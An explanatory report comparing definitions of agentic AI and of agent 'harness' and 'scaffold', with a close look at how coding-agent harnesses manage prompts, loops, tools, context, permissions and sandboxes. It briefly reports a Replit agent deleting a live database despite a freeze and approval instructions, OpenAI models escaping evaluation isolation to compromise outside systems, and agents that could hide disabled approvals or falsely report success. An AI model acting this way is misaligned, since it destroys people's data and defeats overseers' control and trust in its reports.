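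Singapore launched a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says the framework covers AI agents that plan, reason and act independently to achieve objectives for users. Under this description, which is close to IBM's definition, a single agent counts as agentic AI.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries whose definition of AI several governments have borrowed, used "agentic" differently in 2026. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy. It says "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. The working paper behind it, *The agentic AI landscape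 and its conceptual foundations*, based this distinction on the features that existing definitions mention most often, so it describes how others use the terms but gives no independent reason to use them that way. The usage has still spread. A July 2026 report by the Chilean branch of the French research institute Inria cites the OECD paper and lists "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration" as a main characteristic of agentic AI.

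California came close to putting a definition of agentic AI into law. Senate Bill 1106 would have required the state to consider agentic AI when analysing threats to its critical infrastructure. The June 2026 version covered only "stochastic" AI systems, meaning those whose output involves chance, that could do all three of the following: pursue multistep objectives by breaking down or delegating tasks; take actions such as running code or making purchases; and send data outside their own or the user's network or command-line environment.

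In its analysis *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this definition "neither simple nor broad" and said a durable one should focus on what a system does, because developers will change how they build it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that a company could escape the law by using a system without randomness, or one that acts autonomously but only within the company's own network. The center's own proposal covered only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", which would have left out a single coding agent with full access to a company's servers.

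The amended bill dropped "stochastic". It covered systems that break down or delegate goals, adjust their behavior based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and act in the world, for example by executing code, making purchases or "operating outside its own". The official text seems to be missing a noun after "own". The Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held the amended bill on August 13, 2026, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026).

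*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and argues that they repeatedly miss the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. A good definition of "agentic" would not have solved this larger problem.

### Five systems, eight definitions

How much these differences matter becomes clearer when each definition has to classify the same systems:

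- The chatbot has no tools. It receives a message and writes an answer.
- The retrieval assistant answers questions about a company's documents. For every question, its code runs a search and puts the best passages into the prompt, and the model writes one answer.
- The document pipeline is AWS's example. A model labels each document as simple or complex, and code does the rest.
- The coding agent edits files and runs tests in a loop, as in the failing-test example, without asking for permission.
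- The team consists of an orchestrator that divides up a research question and several sub-agents that search the web, each in its own loop.

Some definitions are for "agent" and others for "agentic", so "yes" means the system fits whichever word is being defined. We applied the published wording to reach these verdicts, and the organizations have not issued them.

| Definition | Deciding property | Chatbot | Retrieval assistant | Document pipeline | Coding agent | Team |
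|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Tools in a loop | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reid and colleagues | A loop of planning, acting and observing | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | The system designs its own workflow | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Independent work | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| AWS | Decisions through tool calls | No | No | Yes, with low agency | Yes | Yes |
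| UK government | Autonomous agents that interact | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| OECD | Several coordinated agents | No | No | No | No, only an "AI agent" | Yes |
| California, July 2026 | Adapting and acting without waiting for the user | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All the definitions count the team as agentic, but none clearly includes the chatbot. They differ on the document pipeline, whose model makes one decision but does not choose the steps. That decision is enough to meet AWS's definition, but IBM's requires the system to plan the steps itself. OpenAI's wording might include the pipeline regardless of the decision, because processing documents all night unsupervised is working independently on someone's behalf.

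The retrieval assistant is not an agent under most of these definitions, but a small change to its code would make it qualify under more of them. If the model can itself request one search before it answers, it makes a decision through a tool call and so meets AWS's test, though it still has no loop. If it can also read the results and search again until it has found enough, it is an agent under the definitions used by Willison and by Reid and colleagues. A user may not notice any difference between the three versions.

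Independence is a hard criterion to apply even to the coding agent. If a person had to approve every command, it would still be an agent for Willison and for Reid and colleagues, but OpenAI's "independently" would fit much less well. Under the California text, a company might argue that such a system waits for the user's consent and so falls outside the definition. The state could answer that the text covers what a system "can" do, and that the user can switch the approvals off. This dispute could plausibly arise, since AutoGPT had such a switch.

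The OECD's criterion, the number of agents, is the least stable. Willison found that Claude Code sometimes hands a piece of research to a sub-agent through an ordinary tool call. Under the OECD's criterion, that call would change Claude Code from an AI agent to agentic AI in the middle of a task, and it might change back afterward. Willison's collection also includes a remark by Boris Mann from May 2026 that the phrase "11 AI agents" is meaningless, about as informative as having 11 browser tabs open. The comparison is fair when one program starts all the agents, but less so when they belong to different organizations. Reid and colleagues are concerned with failures that arise between such agents, which no single company's controls can address.

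### Agent washing

Definitions of "agentic" vary so much that almost any vendor can find one that its product meets. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) used the term "agent washing" for rebranding existing products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office tasks), "without substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real, which is no more than 6.5% if there were at least 2,000 vendors.

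The press release does not list the 130 vendors, give criteria for "substantial" or explain how anyone counted. Its only survey is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively and 8% said it had invested nothing, while the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll does not show which vendors are real or support the release's headline forecast that organizations will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Both the count of 130 and the forecast are the judgment of Gartner's analysts, and news reports repeated the count without further support.

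Gartner also sells advice on this market. The June release promoted a report for paying clients, a free guide to seizing the "agentic AI opportunity" and a series of conferences. Gartner calls itself a partner to executives and technology providers, so its customers include both buyers and sellers of agents. Both groups have a reason to pay for its advice, buyers because it warns of fake agents and sellers because it forecasts rapid growth.

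Gartner's forecasts depend on which label it uses. In June, it predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August, it predicted that 40% would have "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Unless Gartner sharply raised its forecast in those two months, it was counting many products as agents that it would not have called agentic AI.

None of this rules out agent washing, and Gartner (2026) later gave a more specific warning about it. In May 2026 it told supply chain managers that most "agentic" features in their planning software interpret questions, make recommendations or hold conversations, and hardly change how companies make decisions. By Gartner's standard, truly autonomous planning software would generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Gartner said vendors who promised this before 2027 were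 overstating what was possible. The release gives no new count of genuine vendors.

A buyer can check a product against Gartner's description, but it is far stricter than most of the definitions in the table. Software that looks up stock levels in a loop and then recommends an order would be an agent by Willison's definition but a relabelled assistant by Gartner's. Calling it an agent would mislead only customers who had Gartner's definition in mind. Products with no loop and no decisions by a model are clearer cases of mislabelling, because they meet almost none of the definitions.

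Gartner's general explanation in 2025 was that models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. That explanation has since proved a poor fit for software development, where agents' abilities have grown rapidly since late 2024, according to Reid and colleagues. They add that software is something of an exception, because a program can check the result and errors show up quickly. Agents still struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work.

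### Is it only a model in a loop?

In November 2023, the developer Josh Bickett posted a cartoon favouring a simple definition of "agent" over a complicated one. It shows a bell curve of intelligence. The characters at the low and high ends both define an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective", while the one in the middle has a textbook diagram full of sensors, critics and learning elements. Willison wrote that he had moved from the left side of the curve to the right.

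If the loop that calls the model has barely changed while the model has improved enormously, the word "agentic" draws attention to the less interesting half of the system. The loop in the failing-test example takes about ten lines of pseudocode, and nothing in those lines is intelligent. The UK guidance says that programmers could build the flexibility of its online shop with traditional code, although the code would become harder to maintain as features were added. Reid and colleagues say that a harness and a scaffold aren't enough to make a competent agent, and that much of the ability of current agents comes from how companies train the models, for example by rewarding them for solving tasks that a program can check. A computer scientist who studies such systems calls the word "agent" "just a brand name" in MIT's *Q&A* on agentic AI.

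The same researcher nevertheless describes agentic AI as AI that takes actions in the world, such as booking a flight. This ability is a difficulty for the deflationary view, because a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. The California committee cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A chatbot could have written the same command, but a person would have had to run it.

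The loop also lets a system change course. IBM retells Ng's story of a demonstration in which the web search tool failed, and the system switched to a Wikipedia search tool and finished the task. A fixed script could have done this only if a programmer had foreseen the failure. But a system that can change course can also take actions nobody intended. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. When a system can make purchases on its own, a person doesn't get the chance to stop them. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the more general point that agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

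*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concludes that researchers should study the capabilities that emerge from the whole system instead of focusing only on the model. This is a good reason to think that a loop matters, but a weaker reason to use the word "agentic", because the consequences depend on details the word doesn't specify, such as which tools are available. A loop whose only tool is a Wikipedia search can waste money and produce a bad answer, but it can't delete a company's records. Willison's favourite variation on the definition, from the software entrepreneur Solomon Hykes, is "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", and the possible damage depends on what the environment contains.

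In Lemkin's case, the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The commands ran anyway, so the software around the model must have accepted them.

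## What "harness" and "scaffold" refer to

The name "harness" for the software around the model is only partly settled. Software testers and people who run benchmarks also use the word for other kinds of programs. Many researchers say "scaffold" instead, and some use both words for different parts of one system but disagree about which word refers to which part.

### From test harness to agent harness

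*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the English word to the Old French *harneis*, meaning armour and equipment. By the early fourteenth century it also meant the straps that connect a draught animal to a cart. Software testers later borrowed the word for the test harness, a set of scripts and stand-in components that runs code under controlled conditions so that engineers can observe what it does. For the leap-year bug in `dates.py`, a test harness would call the date function with February 2024 and compare the result with 29.

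Machine learning researchers then used the word for evaluation harnesses, which run a model on a set of standard tasks and score the results. SWE-bench has one. Test and evaluation harnesses measure work that something else does, while the harness of an agent such as Codex takes part in the work, because it runs the commands the model requests and can refuse them while the task is still under way. Macedo distinguishes the newest meaning from the older ones by this difference in timing.

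Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities had long called the same software a scaffold, or scaffolding. The word is still common in evaluation. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, separates models, scaffolds and benchmarks, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026). The paper also cites 2025 posts by Anthropic and LangChain that already had "harnesses" in their titles. In January 2026, Bolin used "harness" for the loop and execution logic that all versions of Codex share.

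The phrase "harness engineering" became popular a few weeks later. On February 5, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto described his habits with coding agents in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026). Whenever an agent made a mistake, he tried to change something to keep it from ever repeating the mistake. Sometimes he added a line to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions included in the agent's input. Sometimes he wrote a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests. He didn't know of an accepted name for this and had started calling it "harness engineering".

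Six days later, OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), about a team that had used Codex to write a product with roughly a million lines of code, none of them written by hand. The post helped spread the phrase, but after the title, "harness" appears only in a list of things the agents produced, where it means evaluation harnesses. Lopopolo calls the structure around Codex "scaffolding". Within a week, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noticed how little the post used the term. In *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), she guessed that it was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post. She liked the term but expected that somebody would soon use it for a code review agent with a single prompt.

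In March, Vivek Trivedy of LangChain gave the word its widest definition. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and adds, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." This definition covers the instructions in the prompt, the tools and their descriptions, any file system or browser supplied with the agent, and the code that starts sub-agents. *Agent Harness Engineering*, a post on Addy Osmani's website, credits Trivedy with coining "harness engineering", but Hashimoto seems to have used the term first. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) also credit Hashimoto with the term in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, and credit Trivedy with popularizing the formula.

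The formula is handy but too broad to define an agent. Trivedy counts even the simple loop behind a chatbot as a harness, so the formula, taken literally, would make every chatbot an agent. Trivedy explains, however, that a model becomes an agent when the harness supplies things like tools and feedback.

The formula also leaves open where the harness ends and the outside world begins. Gertler and colleagues exclude the environment the agent works on, so in the failing-test run, `dates.py` is outside the harness. An AGENTS.md file in the same folder is harder to classify because it belongs to the project and also instructs the agent. Böckeler's later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), distinguishes the harness that makers build into a coding agent from the outer harness of instructions, tests and checks that users add to suit their own project. Hashimoto was working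 on the outer harness, and Bolin was describing the built-in one.

### One product, five sets of labels

After ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, one of the people behind Hugging Face's glossary asked online why the explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" heard there differed. In the glossary, scaffolding includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the parsing of the model's replies and the rules for managing context. The harness is the part that runs, calling the model, handling the tool calls and determining when to stop.

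Barbaste and colleagues treat "harness" and "scaffold" as near-synonyms. When they do distinguish them, they use "scaffold", rather than "harness", for the structural code, such as the loop and the registry of tools. The harness is the shipped product that contains the scaffold. By these definitions, mini-SWE-agent's scaffold is about 100 lines of Python, while Claude Code's harness includes a terminal interface, a permission system and plugins.

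Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and can pause it for approval, and "scaffold" for additional software that gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. They aren't fully consistent, since their glossary defines an agent as a model with a harness and leaves out the scaffold.

In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) distinguishes scaffolding from the harness by when each runs. In OpenDev, Bui's open-source coding agent, the scaffolding assembles the instructions, tools and sub-agents before the user's first prompt, and the harness does everything afterwards. Gertler and colleagues use "harness" for both.

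Applied to the parts of Codex that Bolin describes, the five definitions give these labels:

| Part of Codex | Hugging Face | Barbaste and colleagues | Reid and colleagues | Bui | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in instructions | Scaffolding | Harness | Not assigned | Scaffolding | Harness |
| List of tools | Scaffolding | Scaffold, inside the harness | Scaffold | Scaffolding | Harness |
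| Loop that calls the model and runs tools | Harness | Scaffold, inside the harness | Harness | Harness | Harness |
| Compaction (replacing a long history with a shorter version) | Both | Harness | Probably scaffold | Harness | Harness |
| Requests for approval | Harness | Harness | Harness | Harness | Harness |

Only requests for approval have the same label in every column. For Hugging Face, compaction counts as both scaffold and harness because the glossary lists context management under scaffolding but elsewhere describes the harness as managing the context throughout the run.

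Gertler and colleagues prefer a single term because the scaffold doesn't stay separate once the agent is running. OpenDev itself, for example, builds its prompt and tool list in advance, but its `refresh_tools` function rebuilds both whenever the available tools change. In Codex, too, outside services can change the tools they offer mid-conversation. When a user changes the approval settings, Codex adds a new message in the same format as the permission instructions it sent at the start. By Bui's definition, the original instructions come from the scaffolding and the new message comes from the harness.

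This is a good argument against dividing the software by time, but a weaker one against Hugging Face's division. A prompt is still a prompt even if a program rewrites it during a run, and someone training a model might want to change the prompts and keep the loop fixed. Hugging Face says the distinction matters most in cases like that. Elsewhere, the better reason to drop the distinction is that a reader who finds "scaffold" in a paper can't tell whether it includes the loop, whereas "the tool descriptions" or "the loop" would be clear.

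### Macedo's four conditions

Using one word for everything around the model still leaves the question of how much software it takes to make a harness. Macedo proposes four conditions, all of which a system has to meet while it is working on a task, and sets a threshold for each:

- Agent loop: the next step depends on what the system observed after the previous one.
- Tool interface: the model can change something outside itself, for example by editing a file. Reading or suggesting text isn't enough.
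- Context management: the software selects what enters and leaves the context window according to the content of the task. Cutting off old text when the window is full doesn't count.
- Control: at least one limit or check works whether or not the model cooperates. An instruction in the prompt therefore fails, and a cap on tool calls passes.

Codex is clearly a harness. It has a loop and a shell tool, compacts long conversations, and has permission settings that limit what the model can do without approval. Inline autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a line as a programmer types, is clearly not a harness, because it has no loop, changes nothing until the programmer accepts a suggestion, and doesn't check the result. Macedo also tested five other coding agents. They all passed, but Macedo concedes that this was almost inevitable because they were chosen as known harnesses.

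Under the threshold for tools, the program around the model in ReAct's question-answering system would not count as a harness, even though the system ran tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This is because the system could search Wikipedia and read pages but couldn't change anything.

Mini-SWE-agent is a borderline case. It has a loop, a command line that can edit files, and limits on cost and the number of steps. But it seems to fail the condition on context management because, according to Barbaste and colleagues, it keeps its entire history in one growing list. Macedo argues that a loop isn't viable without such management, because test results and other output take up limited space in the context window. Mini-SWE-agent still does well on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single bug, but a longer task could fill the window and stop it.

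Macedo's own smallest example has the same problem. It is a loop that reruns a project's tests at every step and reports success only when they pass. Macedo says it meets all four conditions "to the letter", but the description mentions nothing that selects what the model sees. Either this loop isn't a harness, or the threshold for context management is too high. The second seems more likely. Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of Macedo's definition, count mini-SWE-agent as a harness.

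### Does a harness need controls?

Removing the controls is one way to test the fourth condition. The loop that fixed the leap-year bug had two controls, `max_steps` and `permitted`, and the run would have gone the same way without them. AutoGPT came close to running without controls in continuous mode, which switched off the approvals. If AutoGPT had no other controls, it would have stopped being a harness by Macedo's test when the user switched to continuous mode, even though the loop and the commands stayed the same.

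Macedo argues that without controls, nobody can contain the system or tell whether it did what it reports. Both are serious problems, but they arise only because the system can still act without controls. If a developer removes the loop or the tools instead, the model can't carry out the task at all.

Macedo's threshold is too low for a definition based on control. Macedo could reply that control is the point of the metaphor, since the straps on a horse also keep it from bolting, and the definition does include making the agent's work "more trustworthy, auditable, and contained". But a cap on tool calls is enough to qualify, so a cap of one million would make AutoGPT's continuous mode a harness again without protecting anyone. Macedo also accepts Aider, a coding agent that records its edits in version control so that users can inspect and undo them. Macedo's own rule excludes log messages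 because they don't alter the course of a run, and recording an edit doesn't alter it either.

It is simpler to say that a harness can have strong controls, weak ones or none. This also suits the analysis of accidents, where an investigator would want to know which controls a set-up had, whether or not it counted as a harness. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the isolation around them and compromised other companies' systems. Gertler and colleagues report that these evaluations lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In a test that OpenAI developed afterwards, its production harness and system prompt could reduce the measured tendency to attack such systems more than a hundredfold, though this figure is preliminary and applies only to that test.

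### Frameworks, evaluation harnesses and orchestrators

A framework is a library of parts that developers import and must assemble before an agent can run. Examples include LangChain's libraries, AutoGen and CrewAI. A harness is already a working program, and Barbaste and colleagues describe it as something a developer works inside. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, draws a similar distinction. Its *What is an agent harness?* objects to an article that called LangGraph, one of LangChain's libraries, a harness, because a person still has to configure LangGraph. Under Trivedy's slogan, though, any LangGraph code in a finished agent is part of the harness because it isn't the model. The two views are compatible if "framework" refers to the library and "harness" to the running program that a developer has built with it.

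The leading coding agents make little use of frameworks. Barbaste and colleagues examined about four million lines of code and found no agent that runs on a general-purpose framework. Google's Gemini CLI doesn't use either of Google's own frameworks. LangChain, where Trivedy popularized the formula, built its own harness, Deep Agents, on LangGraph. Some harnesses have also become libraries other programs can import, so the distinction between harnesses and frameworks is less clear than it was in 2025.

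An evaluation harness usually wraps an agent, while an agent's harness wraps a model. Suppose a benchmark includes the leap-year bug. The evaluation harness copies the project, starts Codex, waits for it to finish, runs the tests, records whether they pass and moves on to the next bug. Its loop repeats for each task, while the loop in Codex repeats for each step within a task.

Some evaluation harnesses don't run an agent. SWE-bench's harness takes a finished patch, applies it and runs the tests, and the LM Evaluation Harness sends its questions straight to a model. Gertler and colleagues point out that one program can also both run the agent's loop and score the outcome.

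"Orchestrator" has two meanings. Macedo uses it for software that runs predefined steps in a fixed order, which is a workflow. Hugging Face and Barbaste and colleagues use it for a controller that coordinates several agents, each with its own harness. This controller can be a separate program, such as Omnigent, made by the data company Databricks, which coordinates eleven harnesses from different vendors and has no loop for editing code itself. Coordination can also happen inside a harness. Claude Code's harness includes the code that starts its sub-agents, and Barbaste and colleagues count orchestration among the seven subsystems of a harness.

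### What "the same harness" means for a benchmark score

If a company reports that it tested two models "with the same harness", the phrase could mean several things. The same evaluation harness may have graded both models, even though one worked in Claude Code and the other in Codex. In Hugging Face's sense, the same loop may have called both models, but with different prompts and tool descriptions for each. Or everything except the model may have been identical, and only then could a reader attribute the difference in scores to the models. "The same scaffold" would be no clearer, because the two systems could still have different loops in Reid and colleagues' sense, or different prompts in Barbaste and colleagues' sense.

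The omitted details can matter a great deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile app development tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 12% with Cursor, a commercial one. The model completed only one task with OpenCode and six with Cursor, so chance may explain some of the gap, and the comparison didn't equalize computing resources. Still, readers of a table that listed only "Claude Opus 4.5: 2%" could mistake the result of one model and harness combination for a property of the model.

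Gertler and colleagues want every published score to be reported with both the model and the configuration of the harness. The version number of a product such as Claude Code isn't enough, because users can add their own instructions, connect other tools, change the permissions and assign different models to sub-agents. Some agents can also edit their own configuration during a run. The proposed record therefore covers the starting configuration, any important changes during the run and who authorized them, and the final configuration. Claude Code doesn't produce such a record, though its session logs allow a partial reconstruction.

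If the agent's own software writes the record, an agent that can switch off an approval requirement might also be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping the record where the agent can't alter it and comparing it with independent observations of the configuration.

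## What a harness does during a run

A full record of a harness's configuration would have to cover a lot of software. Barbaste and colleagues studied roughly four million lines of source code from eleven agents. Four are from companies that train models (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe), and seven are from other developers (OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw). OpenClaw is mainly a personal assistant that passes coding tasks to other agents. The researchers used a fixed version of each system, in most cases a July 2026 release. They didn't run the systems on a shared set of tasks, so the study explains how harnesses work but not which works best.

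Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so the study's analysis of it relies on a copy from March 2026 that circulated publicly. The researchers consider this copy their weakest evidence. Details also go out of date quickly. For example, Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.1 million between April and July.

The study divides a harness into seven subsystems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses six dimensions, which separate human approval from isolation and include none for sub-agents. The seven subsystems are easiest to understand by following a single hypothetical request. A user asks for every home-made date calculation in an online shop's code to be replaced with the functions in `dates.py`, but `invoices.py` must stay as it is and the tests must still pass.

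### The prompt and the model call

Mini-SWE-agent only fills in two templates before sending this request to the model. One describes the model's role, and the other contains the task and some facts about the computer.

Claude Code builds its prompt from more than a dozen sections and adds the project's own instruction files. It puts the sections that never change first. Model providers can reuse earlier computation when an input begins exactly as a previous one did (prompt caching), so this order can save computation each time the agent loop resends the prompt. Codex has a separate prompt for each generation of model and downloads it from OpenAI's servers, with a built-in copy as a fallback. The same installed version of Codex can therefore send different instructions a week later, which is another reason a version number doesn't fully identify a harness.

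The code may also choose the model. Gemini CLI passes each request through a series of rules and classifiers that pick one of Google's models. One of the classifiers can be a small model on the user's computer.

If the chosen model's reply hits the length limit in the middle of a tool call, a lenient parser can turn the fragment into a request that looks valid, such as an instruction to replace a file with the first half of its new contents. For this reason, Pi rejects every tool call in a reply that hit the limit. A prompt can also misdescribe the harness. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this.

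### The loop

Mini-SWE-agent runs the basic agent loop until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. Recent versions also stop after several badly formatted replies in a row.

Larger harnesses make more decisions between calls. If the model asks to read five files, Claude Code reads them in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time because they might interfere with each other. Some harnesses also check whether the model is stuck. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Claude Code and Codex have no automatic check. A simple counter would miss a model that keeps rewording the same useless search, so after thirty turns Gemini CLI also starts asking a model at intervals whether the run is still making progress.

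Hermes guards against a false report of success, which the simple loop in the leap-year example would have accepted. If the model has edited code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works, the harness continues the run. Aider can run the tests after an edit and return any errors to the model, by default up to three times. The model can't skip the check in either case, but the tests may still miss a wrong date.

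Aider thus places a second kind of loop inside its conversation with the user. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found such combinations in 11 of 13 open-source coding agents, six of which are also in the larger study. Rombaut identified five building blocks:

- ReAct, the ordinary agent loop.
- Generate-test-repair, in which code tests each attempt and returns the errors.
- Plan-execute, in which the model writes a plan before acting on it.
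- Multi-attempt retry, in which the system starts again after a failure.
- Tree search, in which the system explores several possible sequences of actions.

Seven of the thirteen systems use ReAct as their main structure. In Moatless Tools, a setting determines whether the same agent code runs in an ordinary loop or in a tree search that explores promising branches further. Saying that a system uses a ReAct loop therefore describes most of these systems incompletely. Rombaut worked alone and used AI assistants to help navigate the code, but checked their output against the source. Like Barbaste and colleagues, Rombaut didn't measure performance.

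### Tools

Mini-SWE-agent's only tool is the command line, so the model searches the project for the date calculations with `grep`, edits files with `sed` and runs the tests with `pytest`. The harness starts each command in a new shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command. If a `sed` command's pattern matches nothing, the file stays the same and `sed` reports no error, so the model may continue as if the edit had worked.

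To edit a file in Claude Code, the model gives the editing tool the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If the model quotes a calculation that appears in two functions, the tool returns an error, and the model has to quote more of the surrounding text. For most models, OpenCode instead tries nine ways of matching the old text, from exact to approximate. This helps when a model misquotes a line, but the tool may change the wrong one.

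Claude Code has 43 tools. Describing them all in every prompt would take up too much of the context window, so the harness gives the model a core set and a tool for finding the rest. The drawback is that the model may never search for the tool it needs. In Rombaut's sample, the number of tools ranges from 0 to 37, but every agent whose model picks its own actions can read, search, edit and run code. The number mostly depends on how finely the developers divided these abilities into separate tools.

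The eleven harnesses search code mainly by words, file names and code structure. None of them searches it with embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. A search for "date" would therefore miss `expires = now + 30 * 86400`, which adds thirty days' worth of seconds to the current time. The search tool would have worked correctly, but the model would have chosen the wrong search term.

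### Context and memory

Mini-SWE-agent never shortens its transcript, and Rombaut found that it crashes when the transcript no longer fits in the context window. Seven of the eleven harnesses use compaction instead. When the input approaches a threshold, the harness has a model summarize the history and continues the run from the summary.

Claude Code starts compaction when the estimated input comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable window. Afterwards, it restores up to five files to the input so that the model doesn't have to work from the summary alone. Suppose the usable window is 200,000 tokens, the instructions and tool descriptions take up 22,000, and each step adds 3,000. Compaction then starts at 200,000 − 13,000 = 187,000 tokens, which the run reaches after (187,000 − 22,000) / 3,000 = 55 steps. With a summary of 4,000 tokens and five files of 4,000 tokens each, the input changes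 as follows:

| Part of the input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| History of 55 steps | 165,000 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 4,000 |
| Restored files | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 187,000 | 46,000 |

The run can now continue for another (187,000 − 46,000) / 3,000 = 47 steps. But the summary is about one fortieth the length of the history it replaced. It might read: "Replaced the date calculations in 14 of 20 files. All tests pass. Six files remain, including `invoices.py`." This is accurate but omits the user's instruction to leave `invoices.py` alone, so the model will probably edit that file next. The summary may also omit an approach that failed at step 30, and the model could then waste several steps trying it again.

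Harnesses protect against these losses in different ways. Mistral Vibe restores the user's earlier messages alongside the summary, which would save the instruction about `invoices.py` but not the lesson from step 30. Gemini CLI compacts much earlier, at half the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. According to Rombaut, it also makes an extra model call to check whether the summary lost anything important. This check is sensible, but a model that overlooked an instruction when summarizing may overlook it again. Hermes keeps the full history in a searchable database, so the model can recover a detail if it searches for it.

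Some agents limit how long their histories can get. AutoCodeRover, an agent in Rombaut's sample, allows at most 15 rounds of searching and shows at most three full results per query. These limits avoid the errors that a summary can introduce, but the programmer has to guess how much searching a task will need.

Shortening the history also affects the cost. The 55 calls in the example send about 5.7 million tokens in total, nearly all of them repeats that prompt caching makes cheaper. Removing old text changes the beginning of the next input, so the provider can reuse less of its earlier work. For this reason, SWE-agent, which drops old tool results instead of summarizing them, has a setting to trim only every few steps.

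### Permissions and isolation

A harness can control whether a command starts and what it can reach while it runs. By default, mini-SWE-agent runs commands without checking them, but it has an optional mode in which the user confirms each one. It can also run commands in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. A container is usually enough for a benchmark, where the tester can discard a damaged project and start from a fresh copy.

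Codex has four layers of protection. Written rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval. Users can add hooks, which are scripts that block particular actions. If a command needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews it, and the harness refuses the command if Guardian takes too long or returns an unreadable verdict. Finally, a sandbox in the operating system limits which files and network connections the command can use.

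These layers catch different problems. A rule might allow `pytest`, but a project's tests are programs, and a badly written one could email every customer about a changed delivery date. The rule applies only to the command, whereas a sandbox without network access would stop the email. The sandbox would not protect `invoices.py`, though, because the model needs permission to change files in the same folder. Codex keeps the project's version history read-only, even inside a folder that the model can edit.

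If the sandbox is too strict for a task, the model in Codex can call a dedicated tool to request wider access.

The harnesses OpenCode and Hermes each have more than half a million lines of code, but neither has its own operating-system sandbox. OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default. Hermes can run commands in a container or on another machine, and it blocks twelve kinds of destructive command, such as formatting a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

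The two source-code studies differ on whether Gemini CLI isolates the commands it runs. Rombaut lists it as running them without isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the studies examined different versions and a sandbox can exist in the code without being on by default.

None of the eleven system prompts specifies which harmful requests the model should refuse. The harnesses rely on the model's training and any safeguards the provider applies for that.

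### Sub-agents

The model could also split the search for date calculations among three sub-agents, one for each part of the project. In Claude Code and Codex, the model writes each assignment in a tool call, and the code creates a new transcript and sets which tools the sub-agent gets. Codex can also copy all of the main agent's history, or only the last few turns, into the new transcript, without the intermediate tool calls.

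The main agent receives a short report when a sub-agent finishes. This keeps dozens of search results out of the main agent's context window, but it hides how the sub-agent reached its conclusion. If a sub-agent searched only for "date", it may report that the shipping code contains no home-made calculations. The main agent can't tell from the report that the search missed the line containing 86400.

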